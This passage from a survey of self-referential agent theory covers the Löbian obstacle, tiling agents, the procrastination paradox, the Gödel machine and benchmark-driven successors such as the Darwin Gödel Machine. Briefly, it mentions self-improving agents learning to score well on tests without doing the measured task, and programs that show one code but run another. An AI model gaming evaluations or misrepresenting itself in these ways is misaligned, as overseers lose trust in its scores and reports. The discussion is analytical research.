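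A stronger theory for the second check would solve this case, but no fixed choice of theory solves every case. Barasz and colleagues define a series of increasingly demanding FairBots. If a program of PrudentBot's general type defects against unconditional defectors, then beyond some point in the series it doesn't cooperate with any of the FairBots. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that such differences shouldn't matter much to someone confident that both theories are sound.

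### Proof budgets

A limited PrudentBot has a similar difficulty. If it uses the same limit k for both checks and meets DupocBot(k), it must prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it succeeds, S can prove in about k symbols that S has no contradiction of length up to about k. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. If PrudentBot can't complete the check within its limit, it and DupocBot defect against each other, and so do two PrudentBots. If it can, both pairs cooperate. In a separate table of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings, and the other nine depend on similar questions.

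The searches are also far too slow to run, because DupocBot tries every string up to its length limit, and the number of strings grows exponentially with that limit. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them. A practical version would need a better way to find proofs, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too.

### Readable code

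All of these programs rely on the text they read being the text their opponent runs. If an opponent shows one program and runs another, FairBot may have a valid proof about the wrong program. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up, and don't conclude that intelligent agents in general would cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a result about programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player could replace any program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player likes. If neither player chooses a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

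In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras objects that agents built on large language models can't use program equilibrium in its usual form, because they are opaque to one another. Ondras proposes a wrapper, checked in Lean, that binds each agent to the action it declares. The agents then don't need to read each other's code, but all of them have to act through the wrapper.

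## An agent that must trust a successor with the same logic

A FairBot only looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never has to accept that everything the opponent proves is true. An agent that builds a successor, or rewrites its own code, needs a much broader guarantee. The successor will act on proofs the agent hasn't seen, in situations the agent can't foresee, and the agent has to show in advance that this will turn out well. If both use the same theory, the most direct argument needs the reflection principle, which says that whatever the theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can prove that principle about itself.

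### Future versions as part of the environment

AIXI doesn't face this problem, because its definition assumes that its future versions will keep choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. That assumption can fail for a physical machine, since other things in the world can damage or change it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore proposed a framework in which the environment performs all of the agent's computations.

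A policy in this framework describes the agent's state at one moment. The environment is a function that gives the probability of each possible next policy, given all the policies so far, so the agent may not remain the same program from one step to the next. At each step, a utility function gives the sequence of policies so far a score between 0 and 1. Each score is multiplied by a discount factor, and the discount factors have a finite sum. The best initial policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total among those short enough to run on the first machine.

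People who build an intelligent machine choose its initial policy. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares point out that a machine planning its next version faces the same kind of choice. It can use the same tools to judge a radical redesign and a decision to leave its code alone, but in both cases it has to convince itself that the future version will behave well.

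### The suggester-verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares study this problem in a simpler model, where the agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*. The action includes the internal state the agent leaves itself in, so rewriting its code or leaving it unchanged is an action like any other. EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility of taking *a* after observing *o*. The agent needs a definition of this function in the language of set theory so that it can prove things about it, but it never has to calculate the function.

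The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. It also has a suggester, a program that may be clever but that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action *a* together with a proof, in some theory T, of the target theorem:

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, the fallback action for *o*)

The agent checks the proof and takes *a* if it is valid. Otherwise, the agent takes the fallback action. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If everything T proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

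### Proving that a rewrite is safe

Suppose that *a* turns the agent into a successor of the same kind, with a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a theory T′. To approve the rewrite, the agent needs a proof in T of the target theorem for *a*. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. The value of *a* is the average, over the possible next observations, of the value of whatever the successor then does.
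2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, this average would be at least the value of the agent's present fallback action.
3. After each observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that the action it takes is at least as good. This follows from the successor's code.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, then it is.
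5. So whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its fallback action, from lines 3 and 4.
6. So *a* is at least as good as the agent's present fallback action, from lines 1, 2 and 5.

Lines 1 and 2 are the assumptions about the environment that *a* installs the successor and that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one. The full model also allows for a chance that the successor stops working as a program that receives observations and returns actions.

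Line 4 is the reflection principle for T′, restricted to one kind of statement. The designers made the same assumption about T when they concluded that a suggester-verifier agent is safe. The agent can reason the same way about its successor only if T proves line 4.

### The button that nobody presses

Suppose first that the agent and its successor use the same theory, and that this theory has the reflection principle as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets us write down such a theory, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. More specifically, Löb's theorem shows that the theory proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, whatever the successor observes, and so that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

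An inconsistent theory proves everything, and even a simple proof in it can lead an agent astray. Fallenstein and Soares give an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later step is the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

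In the formal version, pressing the button is worth 1 and is also the fallback action. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. By the reflection principle, that action is worth at least as much as the fallback action, so waiting is worth at least 1, which is the target theorem for waiting. The suggester can submit the same proof at every step and keep the agent waiting forever, although the design was supposed to prevent any suggester from making the agent do worse than its fallback policy.

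Suppose instead that the agent and its successor both use ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. Line 4 is then unavailable, so the proof that the rewrite is safe fails. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the agent can't use the proof to approve even an exact copy of itself or a copy with one harmless improvement.

With the button, however, the obstacle is useful. It stops the agent from proving that waiting is safe, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. To the agent, waiting is a rewrite that changes nothing, so the argument that would justify harmless rewrites would also justify endless waiting. Anyone who removes the obstacle must ensure that the paradox doesn't return.

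### Why use proofs at all

The name "Löbian obstacle" comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Tiling agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The draft adds the requirement that an agent shouldn't have to predict exactly what its successor will do, because a successor whose every action the agent can work out in advance is hardly more capable than the agent. It calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

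The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why proofs might matter for self-modification. If each rewrite carried a small, independent chance of disaster, a long series of rewrites would almost certainly end in one. A series of proofs from true axioms avoids the risk that statistical testing leaves at every step, and a computer chip is predictable enough for proofs about programs to apply to it.

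In the discussion below the announcement, a critic objects that so many models of self-improving AI are possible that work on any one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replies that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it fails to do. The announcement compares this to chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from being able to build a chess computer, but someone who doesn't even know how to do that is confused about the game.

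### Descending towers

One way to supply line 4 is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that everything T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. All of these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

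Logicians built such towers long before anyone applied them to agents. In 1939 Alan Turing started with a theory of arithmetic and repeatedly added the statement that the theory so far is consistent, using ordinals to number the levels beyond the finite ones. He showed that every true sentence of the form "every number has property F", where a program can check F for each number, has a proof at level ω + 1 for a suitable description of that ordinal. But the description has to be chosen to fit the sentence, and finding the right one is no easier than determining whether the sentence is true. In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with the reflection principle used in the tower above, and showed that this yields every true sentence of arithmetic.

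Turing and Feferman moved up their towers of theories to gain theorems, whereas a self-modifying agent has to move down with each rewrite. An agent at level ω has to choose a finite level for its successor, and if it chooses a billion, only a billion rewrites remain. The rewrites eventually run out from any starting ordinal, because no descending sequence of ordinals goes on forever. The agent also loses some theorems at each step. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not.

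### Towers without a bottom

It would be better to have an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each trusts the next, but the simplest version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their index, so T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if you raise every index by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it is then inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft avoids this by adding a condition. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular *n*, a theory as weak as PA can check this and so can use the trust axiom. But to raise the numbers in every proof at once, T₀ would need to prove that all numbers pass the check, which is the same as proving that ZF is consistent. PA can't prove that, so the argument for self-trust fails.

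The theories are consistent, and none of them is weaker than PA, but they also prove that ZF is inconsistent, which almost nobody believes. In T₀, assuming that every number passes the check leads to the old contradiction, so T₀ proves that some number fails, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox also returns if each agent in a series uses the next theory in the sequence. Each agent can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed, and it trusts the successor's proofs, so every agent can wait.

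Fallenstein and Soares report a better result by Fallenstein. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next, but only for statements of the form "for every number *l*, *l* has property F", where a program can check F for each number. "The AI doesn't destroy the world by time *l*, for any *l*" has this form if a program can simulate the environment. "Someone presses the button at some time" doesn't, because it requires only that one such time exist. An agent using one of these theories therefore can't use the argument for waiting, because it doesn't trust its successor's proof that the button will get pressed.

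A comparison of two infinite sums of payoffs doesn't look like a statement of the permitted kind, but discounting makes it one. Suppose that action *a* yields the payoff *u*ₜ at time *t*, that the fallback action yields *v*ₜ, and that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With discount factors γₜ, the target theorem is Σγₜ*u*ₜ ≥ Σγₜ*v*ₜ. After time N, the payoffs from *a* can add at most the sum of the remaining discount factors. The target theorem is therefore equivalent to the following claim for all N and M:

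(γ₀*u*₀ + … + γ_N *u*_N) + (γ_N₊₁ + γ_N₊₂ + …) ≥ γ₀*v*₀ + … + γ_M *v*_M

A program can check each case if the payoffs, the discount factors and the sum of all the factors are rational numbers that it can calculate. An agent that reasons this way can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. But it can't have a goal for which delay makes no difference, such as the goal in the procrastination paradox, because the discount factors must have a finite sum.

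Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also has a construction in which the theory never changes. It adds to the theory a symbol κ for a whole number whose value is left unspecified. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This is consistent with any value of κ, by induction. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially. If all the axioms hold when κ is *n*, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is *n*, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is *n* + 1.

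If a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough for the predecessor to approve the successor as long as κ is positive. From outside, we can see that κ can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long. But it is much less clear what κ means to the agent, or why the agent should believe a theory about a number that doesn't stand for anything in its world.

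### Is soundness more than the agent needs?

All of these constructions try to let an agent prove that its successor's theorems are true. *AI reflection problem* discusses a proposal by Wei Dai that would make such a proof unnecessary. The agent already acts on its own theorems, so if it can prove that the successor's theory has exactly the same ones, it seems to have no reason to trust the successor less than itself. Proving that the theorems match is trivial when the two theories are identical.

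But knowing that the two theories agree isn't enough for the agent to predict what will happen if it installs the successor. It can conclude that the successor will act only on statements that the agent's own theory proves. To conclude that those actions will turn out well, it also needs to know that the statements are true, which is the reflection principle again. One commenter considers an agent that approves the successor because the results will be good if the agent's theory is consistent. This agent can copy its theorem prover, but it can't justify copying the decision rule that allowed it to act on the assumption of consistency.

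Checking each proof as the successor finds it doesn't help either, because the agent has to decide whether to build the successor before seeing any of the proofs.

Another proposal in the same discussion is to keep part of the agent fixed. A program M searches for proofs that a new version of a second program, O, would do better than the present one. M replaces O whenever it finds such a proof, but never rewrites itself. M can therefore make O faster and more capable without trusting another version of M. As its author admits, the proposal treats programs as if they were outside the universe, when in fact O could destroy M's hardware by accident. To account for this danger, M would have to reason about what O might do to it, and so about itself.

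Relying on a theory doesn't require a proof that it is sound. People rely on their own reasoning without such a proof, and an agent relies on T whenever it acts on a theorem of T. Relying on a successor in the same way is a reasonable goal, but an agent that acts only on target theorems has no step at which it could do so. The designer has to give it a different rule for when to act, and then show that the rule doesn't also allow it to wait forever.

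### Weaver's warranted assertion

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, proposes such a rule. A machine reasons in a theory S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. Weaver describes four situations in which the machine can't act although it seems that it should be able to:

- An assistant that also reasons in S reports that it has proved A. The machine learns only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out.
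- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long to write down.
- A has the form "every number has property F". The machine has proved that S proves each case of A, but it can't prove A.
- The machine has proved "A is true or A is provable", but can't prove either half.

The machine could handle the first two cases, but not the last two, by treating "A is provable" as permission for the same action. It also can't delete every mention of provability from what it has proved. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Without the mention of provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

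Weaver's solution uses assertible sentences, meaning sentences that have a perfect rational justification. This is broader than having a proof in a particular formal theory. Every sentence A implies "A is assertible". But Weaver leaves out the converse, that if A is assertible then A, because it would affirm the validity of all justifications, including any that rely on the converse itself. He also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

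These restrictions prevent the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, but by definition it would also not be assertible, so L is false. Deriving a contradiction from L's falsehood would require the missing converse, which would imply that L is not assertible and therefore true.

Weaver adds assertibility to a theory of arithmetic S and shows that the enlarged theory proves "every theorem of this theory is assertible". Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theory can't conclude from this that every theorem is true. The machine then follows Weaver's box rule, under which any action permitted by A is also permitted by "A is assertible". This solves all four cases. In the last one, both A and "A is provable" imply that A is assertible, so the machine may act whichever half is true.

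The rule is safe only if S is sound. If S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. If S is consistent but unsound, as with PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and the box rule then permits anything that a contradiction would permit. The machine still can't establish that S is sound, so its designers have to do that and then build their trust in S into the rule.

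Weaver concedes that delegation is harder than these four cases, because a machine that hands over its power to act has to approve all of its successor's future decisions at once. He suggests allowing the successor only to prove theorems, which reduces the problem to the case of the assistant. For a successor that must also act, he uses an infinite sequence of constants, κ₁, κ₂ and so on, each greater than the next. The first machine has to prove only that an action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second machine has to do the same with κ₂. Each machine can then approve the next, and all of them reason in the same theory.

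No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, so the constants can't stand for ordinary numbers. Weaver thinks some oddity like this is probably unavoidable. His argument doesn't require any machine to do more than start the next one, so the procrastination paradox seems to apply here too.

### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives a way for an agent to approve a copy of itself without any extra axioms, though he notes that someone suggested the idea 13 years earlier. In his setup, a program is either offered chocolate, which it should accept, or shown another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. Every program in a chain of successors should accept the chocolate.

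A program is good if it accepts chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors that follows it. The obvious design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor if it can prove the successor is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would have to prove that every provably good program is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, it would have to prove that the false statement "this program is good" has no proof, which Löb's theorem rules out.

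Payor redefines a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same new sense. The definition refers to itself only inside the words "provably good", so the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. To accept a copy of itself, the program now has to prove that every provably good program is provably good, which is trivial. It has to show only that there will be a proof whenever a new successor appears, and no longer has to show in advance that all future proofs will be right.

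Someone outside the system who believes the theory is sound can conclude that every program in the chain will accept the chocolate. The program also accepts the original design as a successor, but it rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that accepts a successor when it can prove that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. Payor calls the solution brittle because it works only when the added layer of proof comes right before another proof search.

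The solution also depends on the kind of goal, which here requires every program in the chain to accept the chocolate itself. Suppose instead that a program counted as good if it either pressed a button or handed over to a provably good successor. For a program that always hands over to a copy of itself, "this program is good" would be equivalent to "it is provable that this program is good". The first statement would then be Henkin's sentence, which is a theorem, so the program would count as good although it never presses the button.

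### Tiling by expected utility

Other recent work on tiling agents has moved away from proof. In a discussion under Demski's November 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because results for agents that use probabilities can apparently be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several such results and defines trust by preference instead of proof. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when it has the chance.

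Their agents use updateless decision theory and judge every option by their original beliefs. One version chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how that behavior came about. The proof is short, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same payoff as one that behaves identically without it. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decisions to trust.

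A second version chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing what it will do elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself, so Demski and colleagues assume that these coordination problems don't arise. They also assume that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each modification changes its response to a single observation. Under these and two further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It satisfies the Vingean principle, because it knows that its future actions will follow the rule but not what they will be.

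The most demanding assumption is that the agent values those unknown actions at least as highly as it would if it knew which action was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then its preference for modifying itself is at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the paper shows that the average error shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows, though the agent may still occasionally prefer to modify itself. The proof also requires that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in another. The paper drops this requirement either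 by letting the agent settle for a policy that may not be the best overall or by making it explore.

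## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself after a proof

The suggester-verifier agent makes a single choice. In 2003, ten years before the Löbian obstacle was named, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a proof-based agent that runs for a whole lifetime. His Gödel machine earns rewards in an environment while it looks for a proof that it should rewrite itself. A rewrite can change any of its software, including the part that looks for proofs.

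### The parts of the machine

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes the machine as a computer with a lifetime of T steps. Its memory at any moment is a string of bits, s, which holds a clock, the latest input, the current output and the software. The software starts as two programs that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites.

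The proof searcher works in a formal theory A. Besides the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, A has axioms that describe:

- the hardware, by stating how each instruction changes s;
- the initial software, bit by bit, including the proof searcher and the axioms themselves;
- the environment, as far as the designers know how inputs depend on outputs;
- the utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until step T.

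The software can contain its own full description for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The time the machine uses to search for proofs is time it can't use to earn rewards, so u also accounts for search time.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, which build proofs with a few special instructions. The instructions let a technique add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a theorem to free memory, or store a candidate program in a variable called switchprog. No instruction can add an invalid step. Another instruction turns part of the machine's current memory into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555". The machine can therefore establish some facts about itself by reading its own memory, although it must first make sure that reading the bits won't change them.

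Each technique has a probability P, which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every technique whose P is at least 2^(−*i*), for 2^*i* × P steps each. If a technique can find a proof in *n* steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of *n*/P steps. That can still be enormous, since a technique of 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of ten, has a P of 10^(−20). Hutter's earlier proof-searching problem solvers also have huge constant overheads, and can't reduce them because their search procedure is fixed, whereas the Gödel machine can in principle rewrite its searcher.

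### The target theorem

The last instruction, check(), tests whether the latest line of a proof is a target theorem. Such a theorem names a time t₁ and has this form:

u(s at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(s at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine keeps running its current software, which goes on searching. The target theorem therefore states that switching now is worth more than continuing, where the value of continuing accounts for every switch the searcher might make later.

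Both sides apply the same function to two memory states that differ in one bit. This protects the machine from the five-and-ten agent's mistake, since an option can't get a low value merely because the machine won't take it. But the comparison changes the bit and leaves the environment at t₁ as it is, so it needs a clear boundary between the machine's memory and its environment.

### One rewrite from start to finish

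One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that can earn the most by pressing a lever again and again. Suppose it lives for 1,000,000 steps, each press takes ten steps and earns 1, and nothing else earns anything. Its problem solver is a time-limited version of AIXI, which has to complete a long set-up phase before it acts. Suppose this phase ends at step 600,000. A rewrite could then go as follows:

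1. A proof technique stores a short program in switchprog: press the lever, then repeat.
2. It chooses t₁ = 50,000, which leaves time to finish the proof. From the axioms, it proves that if switchbit is 1, the machine starts pressing within ten steps and so earns at least 94,999.
3. If switchbit is 0, the problem solver won't press the lever before step 600,000, so only another rewrite could make the machine start sooner. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that another rewrite takes at least 1,000 steps to find. The machine then earns at most 94,900.
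4. The target theorem follows from steps 2 and 3. The check() instruction recognises it, confirms that there is still time before t₁, and sets switchbit to 1.
5. When the clock passes t₁, check() hands control to switchprog. The new program presses the lever until step 1,000,000, and it can delete the proof searcher, which is of no further use.

Step 3 sets an upper limit on what the old software could earn, so the machine doesn't have to predict which rewrites it would otherwise have found.

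### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if A is consistent, then whenever the machine switches after proving a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the right-hand side of the target theorem already covers every alternative the searcher might find later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false.

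The new program doesn't have to be the best one possible. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now, although it has no time to work out the best route. The rewrite is still optimal, because if the agent kept looking for a better one, the shops would close and it would go hungry.

The theorem is also relative to the utility function and the axioms. Consistent axioms can still be false, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a switch is good in the real world. If the axioms wrongly state that the lever gives a reward, the machine will spend its life pressing it for nothing. The machine also ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove in time. A commenter in *AI reflection problem* asks whether the search would ever end, since the first rewrite has to beat everything the machine could find later. The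 search ends in easy cases like the lever, but Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine never proves a target theorem.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code. They prove that it makes the same rewrites as the Gödel machine, so the optimality theorem applies to it under the same conditions.

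### Two objections

The machine's first rewrite may lead to many others. Schmidhuber argues that this is safe, because a proof of the target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites that it affects. But Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons to think that the machine will rarely find such a proof.

Suppose the machine evaluates a successor that is also a Gödel machine and uses the same theory A, but searches faster. The successor will rewrite itself whenever it proves a target theorem in A. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the machine can't prove in general that these rewrites will be good. Fallenstein and Soares consider it undesirable to allow only successors with weaker theories.

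Schmidhuber's example of an easy target theorem concerns a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. This is obviously an improvement to someone who trusts A. But if A were inconsistent, a faster searcher might only reach a disastrous rewrite sooner, and A can't prove its own consistency.

The other objection concerns the alternative to switching, which is to remain a Gödel machine that uses A. If A is inconsistent, the searcher can prove a target theorem for any program, and it might happen to choose the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better than not switching. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, but this helps only if the new program is at least as good as whatever an inconsistent machine might find by luck.

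Neither objection applies to the lever example. The new program never acts on another proof, so the machine doesn't have to trust any, and every alternative loses at least 1,000 steps. A Gödel machine can therefore rewrite itself in some cases, but it has difficulty with rewrites that leave room for further self-improvement, which are the ones it was meant to make.

### Schmidhuber's answer

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber says that undecidability doesn't cause problems, because the machine ignores any improvement whose usefulness is undecidable. He sees no reason to worry about such cases, since humans can't do much either if no proof exists. He adds that results about infinite classes of programs matter little to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

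This is a good answer to the general worry that some improvements have no proof, because a machine that misses them is no worse off than before. It is a weaker answer to Fallenstein and Soares, because they discuss some of the most ordinary improvements, such as a faster copy of the same machine. A human designer who believes that A's theorems are true can conclude that the faster copy will make only good rewrites, but the machine can't. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that A is consistent. People who accept this assumption can apply the theorem to the machine, but the machine can't apply it to itself because it can't prove the assumption.

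The difficulty remains even if the machine has a finite lifetime. It will examine only finitely many proofs, but checking them one by one in advance to make sure that none leads to a bad rewrite would take at least as long as the search itself.

Schmidhuber also suggests that probabilities avoid certain consistency problems, because an event predicted with a probability below 1 can fail to happen without contradicting the prediction. This keeps observations from contradicting the theory, but A still can't prove that its theorems about probabilities are free of contradiction.

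### Attempts to build one

Work on implementing the Gödel machine goes back at least to *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011). Steunebrink described its progress in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). He had built Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the list of functions it is carrying out. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a program has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself.

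Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but not the problem of proof. He was still encoding Sleight's rules in a program that runs on Sleight, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Automated theorem provers also usually assume that the things they reason about stay the same during the proof, but in a Gödel machine those things include the running prover.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), implementing the Gödel machine wasn't feasible until powerful agents based on large language models appeared. But the best-known systems of this kind don't search for proofs, so they replace Schmidhuber's design rather than implement it.

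### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-modification based on tests is older than the Gödel machine. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a procedure that undid a learner's changes to itself unless the learner had gained rewards faster since making them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied a similar idea to agents that write software. They dropped the requirement for proof because in practice nobody can prove that a change to such an agent will help. For example, a new testing tool may help the agent in one set-up but confuse it in another.

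The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
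3. The new agent attempts a small set of benchmark tasks. If it does well, it attempts a larger set.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The table compares the first agent with the best one from each run, including tests with other models and on the other benchmark.

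| Run that produced the best agent | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The changes were practical. For instance, the agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When only the first agent changed the others, progress soon slowed. Without the archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

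The DGM is less self-referential than Schmidhuber's design, in which the machine can rewrite all of its software. The agents can't change the language model, the archive or the way the DGM picks parents.

### Later systems

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its descendants instead of its own score. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its estimates of this success correlate at 0.778 with the measured values, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it runs 2.38 to 6.86 times faster. Its designers also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the exact values would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but the actual system has only estimates from a limited number of tests.

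Another system, HyperAgents, lets agents edit the procedure that produces new agents, and extends the method beyond coding. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change too, because a fixed test can become too easy, or agents can learn to score well without doing what the test is supposed to measure. The system adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

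Reported scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a system by Liu and colleagues that reaches 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems use different models and sets of tasks, so their scores don't show which method is best. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) adds that gains at the end of a run don't show whether any single change fixed the failure that prompted it.

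### The guarantee that tests can't replace

If A's axioms are true, a target theorem covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including new situations and all the later rewrites that follow from the current one. A benchmark score covers only a finite set of tasks that the agent has already attempted. Systems like the DGM avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't have to prove that their successors reason correctly, but they have no guarantee that a change will help in the future.

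Even the measured gains can be too high. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the DGM used during the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a gap.

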